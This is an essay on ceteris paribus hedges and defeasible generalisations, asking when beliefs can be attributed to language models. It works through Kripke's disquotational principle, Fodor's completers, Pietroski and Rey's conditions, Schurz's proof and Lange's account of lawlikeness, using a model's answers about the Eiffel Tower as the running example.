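# Ceteris paribus conditions and defeasible generalisations in attributing beliefs to AI systems

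## Belief attributions and the conditions attached to them

A belief attribution is a statement that a person or system believes a proposition, such as that a colleague believes the meeting is at three. Philosophers use "belief" broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes it as, roughly, the attitude of taking something to be the case, including mundane things nobody is currently thinking about, such as that one has a head. People attribute beliefs to explain and predict what others do, and the predictions are nearly always conditional. The colleague will turn up at three, other things being equal, which requires that she wants to attend and that her train runs.

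A clause that allows for exceptions in this way is a hedge. The best known is the Latin *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal", which economists had long used before philosophers of science and of mind took it up in the 1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), they were interested in it because the generalisations of biology, economics and psychology seem to have exceptions, yet scientists use them to explain and predict things. The generalisations that connect belief with speech and action belong to this group. They matter again now that people attribute beliefs to language models, the programs behind chatbots, whose answers can change with the wording of a question, pressure from the user or an assigned role.

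### One model, one belief

A language model continues text. Its weights are billions of numbers set by training, and they normally stay the same while people use the model. The context varies. It is all the text the model takes in at a given moment, including the user's question or request (the prompt), the conversation so far, and usually some instructions from the company that runs the service. An instance is a model together with the particular text in its context, and one set of weights can serve thousands of instances at once.

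The program uses the weights and the context to compute a score for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. It converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. This random choice is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 "Paris" has a 95 per cent chance of coming next and "Rome" has a 5 per cent chance, a ratio of 19 to 1. At temperature 0.5 the ratio is 361 to 1. At temperature 2 it is about 4.4 to 1, so "Rome" comes next nearly one time in five, although the weights and context are the same.

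Whether a language model can believe anything is disputed. The older literature mostly attributed beliefs to thermostats and chess computers only on theories that require little beyond the right behaviour, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that language models challenge that assumption. If we assume that they can have beliefs, someone who says that a model believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris expects much more from it than one correct answer. Traditional accounts of belief mention assent, surprise when the proposition turns out false, inference from it and reliance on it in carrying out plans, and most add some responsiveness to evidence. Any of these can be absent while the belief remains.

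| What the speaker expects of the model | How it can fail while the belief remains |
|---|---|
| It answers "Paris" to the question where the tower stands | Its instructions confine it to airline refunds; sampling turns up an unlikely token; the user is in Las Vegas and means the replica there |
| It objects when a user writes that the tower is in Rome | The user is drafting a novel in which engineers have moved the tower |
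| It infers that the tower is in France | The question sits inside a long puzzle, and the model never puts the two facts together |
| It sends a visitor who wants to see the tower to Paris | The visitor has only an afternoon, and lives in Las Vegas |
| It changes its answer on good evidence that the tower has moved | The evidence arrives in what looks like a prank |

Human believers show the same pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief describes a recently paralysed person who can no longer act on what she believes, a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet, and an American homebody whose belief that there is a church in Nice has almost no bearing on anything he does.

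Some failures cannot be excused. If the model answered "Rome" to a plain question in a fresh conversation, and gave the same answer to ten rewordings of it, most people would withdraw the attribution. A useful hedge has to separate such failures from the ones in the table. Kemmerling (2006) illustrates the distinction with the claim "Ceteris paribus, ripe lemons are yellow", which still holds if someone paints a ripe lemon blue but would not hold if someone discovered a new variety that ripens blue.

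### The two generalisations

Two generalisations will serve as test cases throughout. The belief–desire generalisation is that if someone wants a thing and believes an action is the best way to get it, they will try to do that action, other things being equal. *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay* (Horgan and Woodward, 1985), a defence of everyday psychological explanation, gives a fuller version. If a person has a desire that no other desire overrides, believes that an action will satisfy it and is within her power, and knows of no available alternative she thinks preferable, then, ceteris paribus, the desire and the beliefs will cause her to act. The ceteris paribus clause is still needed because a person who meets all these conditions can faint or forget.

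For AI models, the generalisation applies to agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser. If an agent's task is to get a visitor to the Eiffel Tower and it believes the tower is in Paris, it should try to book travel to Paris. The task stands in for a desire here, though whether having a task amounts to wanting anything is a further dispute. Such behaviour never tests a belief on its own, because it also depends on goals. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she would rather stay dry, and an agent that books a hotel in Lyon may correctly believe the tower is in Paris but have a different goal.

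According to the sincere-answer generalisation, a subject who believes a proposition will affirm it when asked about it under favourable conditions. The generalisation derives from what the philosopher Saul Kripke called the disquotational principle in *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979). In its simple form, the principle is that a normal speaker of English who, on reflection, sincerely assents to a sentence believes what it expresses. People rely on this form when they attribute a belief based on an answer. A stronger form adds the converse, that a speaker who believes what the sentence expresses, and who is not reticent, will be disposed to assent to it. The sincere-answer generalisation corresponds to this added half, and it is needed to treat a subject's silence as evidence that the subject lacks the belief.

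Each of Kripke's qualifications excludes a particular kind of problem case. A "normal speaker" uses the words with their standard meanings. "On reflection" excludes inattention and momentary confusion, and "sincerely" excludes lying, irony and acting. The clause about reticence covers people who conceal their views out of shyness or to avoid giving offence. Some of these qualifications apply readily to language models, though users routinely give models parts to play, whereas acting is unusual in most human conversation.

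Kripke feared that an astute reader might still find a qualification he had missed, and Kemmerling thinks Kripke's own main example reveals one. Pierre, a Frenchman who has heard good things about London, assents to "Londres est jolie". He later moves to London, picks up English from his neighbours, dislikes what he sees and assents to "London is not pretty", without realising that the two names refer to the same city. Kripke's principle, together with ordinary translation, implies that Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it is not. Kemmerling replies that a standing readiness to assent to the opposite sentence is itself an abnormal circumstance, so neither assent, taken alone, justifies an attribution. A model that affirmed a proposition in English and denied it in French would raise the same difficulty. Kemmerling adds both this exclusion and a general ceteris paribus clause,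 because he thinks nobody has reason to believe the list of abnormalities is now complete.

### What can be lawlike

"The model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is a statement about one subject. Like "this lump is salt", it is not a law. Anything lawlike must be in something related to the statement, and there are two candidates.

A speaker who draws predictions from a belief attribution relies on a generalisation. Horgan and Woodward compare the ordinary user of psychological concepts to a historian or detective, who uses causal generalisations but does not invent them. They also separate the general principles of everyday psychology from the claim that people have the beliefs and desires others attribute to them. The principles are conditional, so they could all be vacuously true in a world with no believers. So a successful argument that the sincere-answer generalisation is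 lawlike would leave open whether any language model believes anything.

The other place a ceteris paribus condition can attach is the conditional that the attribution implies: if someone asked the model under favourable conditions where the tower is, it would say Paris. This conditional is also about a single subject, but it covers indefinitely many possible questions, most of which nobody will ever ask. It can therefore serve some of the purposes of a law, as "if someone put this lump in water, it would dissolve" does for the salt. According to dispositional theories of belief, believing consists entirely in such conditionals being true.

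Keeping these apart matters most when a prediction fails. Written out, the prediction has three premises:

1. Any subject that believes a proposition, and faces a question about it under favourable conditions, affirms it.
2. The model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.
3. Someone has asked the model about this under favourable conditions.

Suppose the model answers "Rome". Then at least one premise is false, but logic alone does not settle which. A critic of the attribution will reject the second premise and a defender the third, while someone who doubts that belief has any regular connection with speech may reject the first. The philosopher Carl Hempel used the word "proviso" for assertions like the third, which say that nothing is at work in the case at hand beyond what one has taken into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ceteris paribus laws warns against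 confusing such an extra premise, which testing requires, with a clause inside the law. In the argument above, "favourable" limits the range of the generalisation in the first premise and places one occasion within that range in the third.

Whether the first premise is lawlike can be judged by the roles that laws play, which is where the philosopher of science Marc Lange begins his account, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws*. Laws figure in explanations and predictions, their instances confirm them, and they support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened had things been different. The sentence "All the fruits in my basket are red" may be true without playing any of these roles. If the owner had put in a green apple, the apple would have stayed green and the sentence would have been false. Being in the basket doesn't explain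 any fruit's colour either. Five red fruits from the basket are no guide to the colour of the sixth, unless there is something more to know about how the owner shops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* credits the link with confirmation to Nelson Goodman.

A generalisation about a model's answers can be accidental in the same way. "The model answered 'Paris' to every question about the Eiffel Tower this morning" may be true because thirty pupils typed in the same line from a worksheet. It would then give little reason to expect "Paris" if the question were worded differently or the user insisted on Rome. Attributing to the model the belief that the tower is in Paris implies something about those cases too.

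A generalisation can be lawlike in this sense and still have exceptions. Lack of vitamin C does not cause scurvy in every case, but the generalisation that it causes scurvy still supports the claim that a sailor who fell ill would have stayed well on a better diet. Some philosophers conclude that such generalisations are non-universal laws. Others reserve the word "law" for universal truths and say that explanation can do without laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards this difference as partly terminological. Kemmerling raises a doubt that matters more here. He holds that generalisations like the two test cases, once hedged, are conceptual truths. On his view, if someone wants something and believes it is easy to get and unobjectionable, but does not try to get it, we can know a priori that something abnormal has occurred. If he is right, instances do not confirm these generalisations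 in the way that cases of scurvy confirm a claim about diet, so the generalisations lack one of the marks of a law.

### Kinds of hedge

"Other things being equal" covers several conditions. In *Ceteris paribus laws* (2002), Gerhard Schurz first divided them into comparative and exclusive conditions.

A comparative hedge requires that other factors stay the same. Ceteris paribus, the more confident a person is that it will rain, the more likely she is to take an umbrella. The claim compares two states of a person that differ in her confidence, and in whatever that confidence influences, but not in other factors, such as how much she minds getting wet. Experimenters can test such a claim without identifying the other factors, because random assignment spreads them evenly. A researcher could insert "The Eiffel Tower now stands in Rome" into a randomly chosen half of a large set of conversations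 and compare how often the model answers "Paris" in each half. Strictly, the result would hold only for conversations like those in the set.

An exclusive hedge requires that interfering factors be absent. Both test generalisations have hedges of this kind, and holding other factors constant does not satisfy them. Two conversations could match in every respect and each contain an instruction to answer all geography questions falsely. Other things would then be equal, but the sincere-answer generalisation would fail in both. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright suggested that "ceteris paribus" is better read here as "other things being right".

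Schurz developed this contrast in *Ceteris Paribus and Ceteris Rectis Laws* (2014). A literal "other things being equal" law is universal with respect to the remaining factors, since a change in one quantity must bring a change in the other as long as those factors stay constant, whatever their values. An "other things being right" generalisation is existential, since the connection need only hold for some values of the remaining factors. That is far easier to satisfy, and Schurz concludes that the two differ crucially in how well evidence can confirm them and in how lawlike they are. Many everyday claims mix the two. The umbrella claim, for example, compares levels of confidence but also presupposes that nobody in the comparison is sleepwalking.

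Exclusive hedges are in turn either definite or indefinite. With a definite hedge, the speaker can list the interfering factors, and so can replace the hedged claim with a strict one of the form "whenever A and C, then B", where C rules out everything on the list. Kripke's principle is definite because it includes its qualifications and is meant to hold whenever they are met. With an indefinite hedge, the speaker cannot give a complete list. The stock example is "Birds can fly", which has further exceptions even after we rule out penguins, broken wings and oil slicks. Kemmerling's amendment turns Kripke's definite hedge into an indefinite one. In the example of the model and the tower, a definite version might read "it will answer 'Paris' unless its instructions forbid the subject or the user has given it a part to play", but the table above already contains exceptions that this leaves out.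 Schurz recognises a further, "normic" kind of exclusive hedge, close to the everyday "normally". It requires either probabilities or defeasible reasoning, in which one draws a conclusion but is prepared to give it up if a further fact overturns it.

### What "favourable" can mean

The sincere-answer generalisation includes the hedge "under favourable conditions", which people do not always use in the same sense.

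The conditions attached to a belief attribution may be the usual ones. The generalisation is then about what happens in most of the situations the subject is actually in, and we can test it by counting how often it holds. But the subject may not reveal its beliefs in those situations. In Moscow in 1937, people asked about the purges usually hid what they thought. Similarly, a model used almost entirely to answer one airline's customers, under that airline's instructions, usually changes the subject when asked about the Eiffel Tower.

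Or they may mean ideal conditions, in which nothing interferes. Physicists assume such conditions when they describe a planet's orbit as an ellipse, ignoring every force on the planet except the sun's gravity. Ideal conditions rarely or never occur, so applying the generalisation to real cases requires some account of how far those cases depart from the ideal. For a person, the ideal might be a reflective, unafraid speaker who understands the question perfectly. The ideal for a language model is less obvious. An empty context removes the pressure and the role-play, but it also removes much of what makes the model behave as an assistant that answers questions.

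Third, the conditions may be specified in advance. Before running anything, an investigator might write down that she will ask fresh instances a neutral question in ten wordings at temperature zero, where the program always picks the most likely token. She might add that she will withdraw the attribution unless at least nine of the answers are "Paris". Her conditions may be badly chosen or leave out something that matters, but she has committed herself to a test that the attribution could fail.

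Last, "favourable" may mean only "such that the belief shows itself". The sincere-answer generalisation is then that a subject who believes a proposition gives an affirmative answer when asked about it under conditions in which the belief shows itself in an affirmative answer. This is true of every subject and every proposition, so it rules nothing out. For example, someone could attribute to the same model the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, even though it has answered "Paris" ten thousand times, by claiming that conditions were unfavourable each time because the belief about Rome did not show itself. The model's record fits this attribution exactly as well as it fits the belief that the tower is in Paris.

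An investigator can unintentionally empty a belief attribution of content by adding exceptions one at a time. Lange imagines someone who announces that she can run a four-minute mile and, after each failure, reveals a proviso she had not mentioned, such as "not on this track" or "not on sunny Tuesdays in March". It soon becomes clear that she never committed herself to anything. An investigator who requires right answers to at least nine of ten wordings of a question can end up equally uncommitted if, after every wrong answer, she finds a reason not to count that wording. Each reason may even be a good one on its own. Kemmerling insists that his own clause must not amount to "ripe lemons are yellow, unless they aren't", and critics of indefinite hedges object that such hedges amount to exactly that.

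## Whether a hedged generalisation is false or empty

The complaint that an indefinite hedge makes a generalisation empty is one half of a dilemma that Marc Lange set out in 1993. He argued that many statements people accept as laws are either false, because they state a relation that does not hold, or empty, because they state no relation at all. The same argument applies to the belief–desire generalisation.

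1. Without its hedge, the generalisation covers everyone who wants a thing and believes an action is the best way to get it. Some of these people never try to do the action, so the generalisation is false.
2. Writing in the exceptions one by one does not make it true, because the list never ends. Rupert (2007), in *Realization, Completers, and Ceteris Paribus Laws in Psychology*, mentions people who hate the action's consequences far more than they like the goal, who think they are incapable of it, who get distracted or who have a sudden brain haemorrhage, and he adds that no one can say precisely where the list stops.
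3. "Unless something interferes" covers whatever the list leaves out. But if "interferes" just means "stops her from trying", the generalisation now says that she will try unless she doesn't.
4. That is a truth of logic. It cannot explain why anyone did anything, and no observation could count for or against it.

Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, argue that Lange misread Hempel when he credited him with the dilemma. In Hempel's example, an astronomer predicts the motions of two bodies from Newton's laws and must assume that only their mutual gravity acts on them. That assumption excludes magnetism, friction and even, as Hempel put it, angelic influences, yet it can be stated in one line: the total force on each body equals the gravitational pull of the other. It is a proviso in Hempel's sense, and the laws themselves need no hedge.

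Lange's example from physics is a metal bar that expands in proportion to the rise in its temperature, unless someone is hammering on its ends. Earman and Roberts reply that physicists tacitly assume there is no external stress on the bar and could easily say so, which makes the hedge merely "lazy". The dilemma is harder to avoid in psychology and economics, because their own vocabulary cannot describe everything that might interfere with their generalisations; "brain haemorrhage", for instance, is not a psychological term.

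### Completing the generalisation from below

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who defended explanation by belief and desire as a serious science, accepted that psychologists cannot get rid of their hedges but rejected the third step of the argument. He thought a hedge stands for a real condition that some other science could describe. In a 1987 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he saw no reason so far to doubt that hedges "can be discharged in the vocabulary of some lower-level science", such as neurology, biochemistry or, at worst, physics.

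Fodor made the idea exact in 1991. Suppose Ann wants coffee and believes that going to the kitchen is the best way to get it. Some physical state of her brain, R, constitutes this combination of want and belief, and Fodor calls such a state a realiser. A further condition C is a completer for R, with respect to her trying to go to the kitchen, if and only if:

- R and C together are strictly sufficient for her to try;
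- R on its own is not;
- C on its own is not.

Ann's completer would include a steady blood supply to the brain, working nerves and much else. If she faints while getting out of her chair, part of the completer was missing. The last clause excludes conditions that would produce the result without the want and the belief, such as an electrode that would make her move whatever she thought.

On a simple account, "ceteris paribus, if A then B" is true if and only if every realiser of A has a completer with respect to B. The generalisation then asserts that certain conditions exist, so it is not a truth of logic, but it does not specify those conditions. Keil, in *How the Ceteris Paribus Laws of Physics Lie*, points out that requiring a completer to exist is different from specifying one, and he sees no real progress until someone specifies it.

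Peter Mott showed in 1992 that the simple account also has a logical fault. *On the Schiffer-Fodor Controversy over Ceteris Paribus Psychological Laws* (Fischer Servi, 2005) sets out the three principles he used: first, for any true hedged generalisation about the mind, some further psychological state can overturn it; second, "ceteris paribus, if A then B" and "ceteris paribus, if A then not B" are never both true; third, whatever realises a combination of states also realises each state in it.

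Suppose Ann's baby is asleep in the kitchen and she dreads waking him. Ceteris paribus, someone who wants coffee and has this dread stays in her chair. But every realiser of this larger combination also realises the original want and belief, so by the simple account it has a completer with respect to going to the kitchen. It follows that, ceteris paribus, someone in Ann's position goes to the kitchen. By the second principle, these two generalisations cannot both be true. On the simple account, a hedged generalisation stays true whatever is added to its antecedent, so it is not defeasible.

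Fischer Servi doubts the first and third principles. She thinks only physical causes could stop a newborn who wants milk from searching for the breast. This doubt does little to help the simple account, because the contradiction needs just one generalisation that a further mental state can overturn, and the belief–desire generalisation is an obvious case. Her other doubt matters more, because the argument fails if the physical state behind a conflict of desires doesn't contain a separate realiser of each desire.

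Stephen Schiffer objected to the simple account on different grounds. Many philosophers take wants and beliefs to be functional states, so a state counts as a want for coffee because of its typical causes and effects, whatever it is made of. Different physical mechanisms could then realise the same want, and Schiffer thought it unlikely that every one of them would have a completer for every generalisation. Some might lack one because of how they are constituted. A single such realiser makes the generalisation false for everybody, even if all the others conform.

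This problem gets worse as the range of believers widens. Millikan (1999) argues in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* that if psychological terms name properties with many kinds of realiser, then the psychologies of humans, apes, Martians and robots have to be different sciences. If language models have beliefs, the realisers are patterns of arithmetic on computer chips. Nothing guarantees that these patterns have completers in every case where the human realisers do.

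### Fodor's second attempt

Fodor changed the account in response to the objection. In the new version, "ceteris paribus, if A then B" is true if and only if each realiser of A either has a completer with respect to B or has completers for many of the other laws that have A as their antecedent. He reasoned that a brain state counts as wanting coffee because it does most of what wanting coffee does. A state that failed at nearly all of it would not be a realiser, and a realiser's failure in a single respect can be allowed as an exception to the law.

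Mott replied with the sentence "Ceteris paribus, if a person is thirsty, then she will eat salt." Presumably few realisers of thirst, if any, have a completer for eating salt, but each has completers for plenty of genuine laws about thirst, such as the law that thirsty people look for water. Every realiser therefore meets the second condition, and the sentence about salt comes out true. It would not help Fodor to object that some odd state of the nervous system would no doubt combine with thirst to produce salt-eating, because the realisers with that completer would then meet the first condition instead.

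Arnold Silverberg proposed amending the second condition so that it can excuse a realiser only if sufficiently many other realisers of A have completers with respect to B. Earman and Roberts think this deals with the salt-eater case, though, like Silverberg, they worry that "sufficiently many" is as vague as "ceteris paribus". The amendment also works only if completers for absurd generalisations are rare, and there is reason to think they are common.

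Fischer Servi defends Fodor without amending his account. In her reading, he took for granted a network of statements that already qualify as lawlike and asked only what makes its hedged members true. Nobody would include the sentence about salt in that network. This is a fair account of what Fodor set out to do, but it does not resolve the dilemma. His test applies only to statements already counted as lawlike, so we cannot use it to decide whether the sincere-answer generalisation is lawlike or empty.

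Robert Rupert's 2007 paper is part of a dispute about which physical states count as realisers of a psychological property. A stricter standard for realisers would leave fewer of them without completers, and so fewer exceptions for Fodor's second condition to cover. In *Ceteris Paribus Laws, Component Forces, and the Nature of Special-Science Properties* (2008), Rupert questioned the assumption that mental states are by nature functional states, and argued that hedged laws have no exceptions.

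His model is a thrown baseball. The earth always pulls on it according to the law of gravitation, but the ball's path depends on how that pull combines with other forces. In the same way, wanting coffee always produces one particular psychological force, and believing that the kitchen is the place to get it always produces another. Usually the two forces combine to make Ann try to go to the kitchen. When they don't, either a further psychological force, such as her dread of waking the baby, has changed the result, or the law governing the combination has failed because fundamental physics took precedence.

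This moves the hedge from the law about wanting to the law about how psychological forces combine. Rupert accepts that nothing ever happens contrary to physics. If so, physics will have taken precedence whenever a person does something other than what the psychological forces favour. The view therefore needs a way to identify the forces apart from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Rupert proposes to characterise them all together, by their places in the best overall theory of the mind. That may work for a finished psychology, but it gives little help with a single generalisation whose standing is in doubt.

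### Explaining each exception

Fodor's completers, if they exist, are in place before any exception occurs. In *When Other Things Aren't Equal* (1995), Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey require something only once there is an exception. They compare the hedge to a cheque, because whoever asserts the generalisation promises that they can explain each failure by citing an independent factor, and the cheque is no good if nobody can.

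They do not say what hedged generalisations mean. They offer conditions that are supposed to be enough for one to be true without being vacuous. Simplified a little from Earman and Roberts's statement of them, the conditions for "ceteris paribus, whatever is F is G" are:

1. F and G are properties of a kind that can appear in laws.
2. Whenever something is F but not G, some other fact explains why, either alone or together with the generalisation. That fact must also explain something else, which neither follows logically from the failure nor depends on it causally.
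3. In at least one actual case, either being F and the generalisation together explain why something is G, or an independent fact of the kind just described explains why it is not.

Requiring the explanation of an exception to explain something else as well keeps the promise from being empty. If Ann stays in her chair because her blood pressure dropped, the drop also explains why she turned pale. If the only evidence of an obstacle is that she stayed in her chair, the explanation does not count. This requirement rules out the excuses of Lange's runner, because sunny Tuesdays explain neither her failure nor anything else about her running.

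However, the conditions are too permissive. Earman and Roberts consider "Ceteris paribus, all spherical bodies conduct electricity." A glass marble does not conduct, and its molecular structure explains both this and some of its thermal properties. Every other sphere that fails to conduct has a similar explanation, so the second condition is satisfied. A single marble is enough to satisfy the third. The generalisation therefore passes, and so does its opposite, since a copper ball conducts because some of its electrons move freely, which also explains why it carries heat so well. Neither explanation involves the object's shape. The conditions require an explanation of why G is absent, but they don't require F to be relevant to G.

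Fischer Servi constructs a version for psychology. Suppose something in Bob's body inhibits the growth of new blood vessels, and this both keeps him free of cancer and helps to explain a vascular disease. "Ceteris paribus, if Bob is depressed, he will get cancer" then satisfies the conditions. It looks like a psychological law, but it satisfies them only because of Bob's physiology.

An obvious repair is to require that the interfering factor cause the failure only in combination with F. The sentence about spheres would no longer pass, because the marble's molecular structure causes the failure independently of its shape. But Pietroski and Rey want to allow what they call catastrophic interference. Fischer Servi's example is a stroke, which can stop a person from pursuing her goals independently of her desires. The repair would rule out such explanations, although these cases are a large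 part of the reason for having a hedge.

Woodward (2002), in *There is No Such Thing as a Ceteris Paribus Law*, calls the major analyses "complete failures" on their own terms. His best-known counterexample is "All charged particles accelerate at n metres per second squared", for any n. For a particle of mass m and charge q, the completing condition can be an electric field of strength E = mn/q and no other forces. The charge and the field together guarantee the acceleration, but the charge alone does not, and neither does the field alone, since a neutral particle would not accelerate in it. If n is 10 and the particle is an electron, the field is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ volts per metre. Doubling the field gives an acceleration of 20. On such an analysis, charged particles therefore accelerate, ceteris paribus, at both 10 and 20 metres per second squared.

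The electron differs from the marble in that its charge is relevant to how it accelerates, but charge gives no reason to expect 10 rather than 20, and the completing condition determines the number. Henschen, in *Ceteris paribus conditions and the interventionist account of causality*, lists "All human beings speak French" among the sentences that Woodward thinks the completer account lets through. It gets through because being human does not guarantee speaking French, but a human being brought up among French speakers will normally speak it, and a cat brought up among them will not. Schurz's example, "If a person looks to the right, she will see a kangaroo", needs only the completing condition that a kangaroo is there.

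### Schurz's proof

In 2001 Schurz proved a general result about Pietroski and Rey's conditions that covers these examples. Let B be any type of event whose occurrences and non-occurrences have deterministic causes that can be identified independently. Let A be any other type of event that is suitable for laws and neither guarantees B nor rules it out. Then "ceteris paribus, if A then B" satisfies the conditions.

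If A occurs and B follows, the second condition requires nothing. If A occurs and B does not follow, then by assumption some independently identifiable cause prevented B, and citing that cause meets the condition. One case of this kind also meets the third condition, and A and B were chosen to meet the first. The argument works equally well with B and not-B exchanged, so "ceteris paribus, if A then not B" also meets all three conditions.

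On this analysis, the hedged generalisation amounts to the claim that whenever A happens, something identifiable determines whether B happens. That is not quite a truth of logic, because it would be false if B were a matter of chance. Schurz therefore calls the conditions almost vacuous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the presupposition of determinism is too weak, because it establishes no connection between A and B, and also too strong, because it disqualifies even good generalisations about random processes.

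### A model that believes something and denies it

None of these philosophers applied the tests to a language model, so what follows extends their arguments. Suppose a model runs at temperature zero, on hardware that does the arithmetic in the same order every time. The weights and the context then fix every token, and anyone who has both can repeat the run to check this. Now consider the perverse generalisation that, other things being equal, a model that believes p denies p when asked about it.

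This generalisation uses the same terms as the sincere-answer generalisation, so if one meets Pietroski and Rey's first condition, the other does too. Its exceptions are the cases where a model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and says so. The weights and the context caused each of those answers. But a critic might say that billions of multiplications don't explain anything, or that the relevant part of the weights is the belief itself, when the condition requires some other fact.

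The context can supply an independent explanation of the model's answer. For example, the model may have been instructed to answer truthfully and in one word. This helps to explain why it said "Paris", and also why it answered "Danube" a minute earlier when the user asked which river flows through Vienna. That earlier answer cannot depend on what the model said later. Without such an instruction, the model's training to answer questions accurately will usually provide the explanation. So the perverse generalisation seems to pass.

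Requiring the interfering factor to work only in combination with the belief does not solve the problem. An instruction to be truthful produces "Paris" only in a model that believes the tower is in Paris, and the belief does not produce "Paris" without some such prompting. Fodor's simple account has the same problem. An instruction to answer all geography questions falsely, given a model that reliably follows instructions, is a completer for the denial. The belief also matters to the result, as charge matters to acceleration, because a model that believed the tower was in Rome might have followed the same instruction by answering "Paris".

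On a strict reading, random sampling makes both the perverse generalisation and the sincere-answer generalisation fail. In the earlier example, "Paris" has a 95 per cent chance of coming next and "Rome" has a 5 per cent chance. The weights and the context do not determine which one comes next, so the exceptions to the perverse generalisation lack the explanations they need. The occasional "Rome", which is an exception to the sincere-answer generalisation, lacks an explanation for the same reason.

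Relaxing the standard to accept any explanation that makes the exception very probable would favour the perverse generalisation. Its exceptions are the "Paris" answers, which the model was 95 per cent likely to give, while the exceptions to the sincere-answer generalisation are flukes.

In practice the program usually draws its random numbers from a formula that starts from a number, the seed. If a draw below 0.95 yields "Paris" and anything higher yields "Rome", then a draw of 0.97 is a checkable cause of "Rome". The seed also helps to explain which other tokens the program picked in the same reply. If the seed counts as a cause, the system is deterministic again and both generalisations pass. Only a physical source of genuine chance would prevent this, and both generalisations would then fail.

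The perverse generalisation lacks a particular kind of relevance. "A model that believes p, and has instructions to answer falsely, denies p" is a respectable claim. The perverse version moves the instruction into the hedge, where it produces the result without being stated, as the kangaroo does in Schurz's example. Strevens (2012), in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges*, offers one way to prevent this. He notes that for almost any F and G some contraption could lead from one to the other, so saying that a mechanism connects them is nearly trivial. On his account, a causal generalisation concerns the particular mechanism that investigators have in mind. Boyle's law is about what happens inside the gas, not about a weasel that sees the pressure rise and hits a switch to reduce the volume. For the sincere-answer generalisation, the mechanism would be whatever leads a model from what it takes to be true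 to its answer when nothing directs it to mislead.

Few people can yet describe that mechanism in any detail, so a test that does not need such a description would be useful. An investigator could fix the conditions in advance, in terms that do not mention the answer. The perverse generalisation would then pass only if models that believe p deny it more often than otherwise similar models that do not. Suppose she asks a plain question about p a hundred times to each of two versions of a model that differ only in whether they believe p. If the believing version denies p twice and the other denies it forty times, the perverse generalisation has failed. Its defenders cannot save it by adding an instruction to answer falsely, because the conditions she fixed did not include one. The test also works when answers are randomly sampled, since it compares frequencies and does not require a cause for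 each answer.

The comparison assumes that she can tell which version has the belief before she hears the answers. She might rely on the fact that the developers trained only one version on documents that state p, but whether such training produces a belief is part of the dispute. If she has only the answers to go on, the comparison is circular. Earman and Roberts had raised a related difficulty. They agreed that a hedged law's antecedent must be relevant to its consequent, but they suspected that nobody could explain this relevance without already understanding what a hedged law is.

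## How hedged generalisations could still be lawlike

Completers are only one way to understand a hedge, so their failure does not show that hedged generalisations are empty. Other philosophers have asked how well a generalisation holds when circumstances change, or whether it describes an underlying tendency or what normally happens.

### Which interferers matter

Lange (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, offers a solution to the dilemma he had posed nine years earlier. His example is the law that every compound contains its elements in fixed proportions by mass, ceteris paribus. Ruby is an exception, because chromium atoms replace some of its aluminium atoms at random. Polyoxyethylene is another, because its chain molecules vary in length. A chemist who knows why these two are exceptions can read the hedge as "unless the compound is like one of these". She can then argue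 that DNA is a similar exception, since its molecules vary in length and some of its subunits can replace others.

She can argue this without first measuring the proportions in any sample of DNA. This independence separates a meaningful hedge from an excuse. In the 2002 version of Lange's story about the four-minute mile, the runner says his hedge covers muddy tracks, an injured leg and anything similar. He could fairly add a blistered foot. But when he fails again, in good health and on a good track, he claims that racing on the third Sunday in March counts as similar. Nothing about mud or injured legs supports this, and the hedge no longer has a definite meaning.

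Earman and Roberts worry that a whole scientific community could quietly change what it counts as interference to fit new data. Lange replies that explicit terms offer no better guarantee, since chemists could also misapply the word "polymer" to DNA. He is right that nothing guarantees good faith, but a new excuse is easier to expose where people already agree on many exceptions and on why they are exceptions.

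Scientists also don't need to know every factor that could interfere with a law. Under Boyle's law, the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume stays constant at a given temperature. Its discoverers knew nothing of the forces between molecules, which cause small departures from the law. On Lange's view, they needed to know only the factors that arise often enough, and cause large enough errors, to make the law unreliable for its intended purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the economic example of a comet that destroys all life, which would stop a rise in supply from lowering prices. Economists can ignore comets because they so rarely hit.

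An accidental generalisation can be reliable too, so Lange needs something else to distinguish laws. He considers sets of truths that include everything that follows logically from their members, and calls such a set stable if all its members would still hold under every supposition consistent with it. Suppose all the wires on a table are copper and all the pears on a tree are ripe, and a set includes the fact about the wires but not the one about the pears. Now suppose that either some wire had not been copper or some pear had not been ripe. This is consistent with the set, but in many contexts we have no reason to say that all the wires would still have been copper, so the set is unstable. Lange thinks a similar argument shows that any set containing some accidents but not all of them is unstable, and that the laws of physics form a stable set.

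Lange relaxes the requirement on laws for sciences such as ecology. Their laws need only be reliable enough for the field's purposes, and only under suppositions that matter to its researchers. His main example is the area law, S = cA^z, which relates the number of species on an island, S, to its area, A. The constants c and z depend on the kind of animal and the group of islands. If z is 0.3, an island ten times as large has about twice as many species. The law might fail if the earth had no magnetic field, because cosmic rays might then have prevented life, but this possibility doesn't concern people who study islands. The law would still hold if birds had organs that slightly weakened gravity, even though the laws of physics rule out such organs. Lange concludes that such a science could have laws whose necessity does not derive from physics. He leaves open whether the study of islands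 has any.

For human speakers, the sincere-answer generalisation is a good candidate for a law of this kind. People have long experience with lies, jokes and misunderstandings, and they can compare a new case, such as an answer given under hypnosis, with familiar ones. The generalisation is also reliable enough for most purposes for which people ask each other questions.

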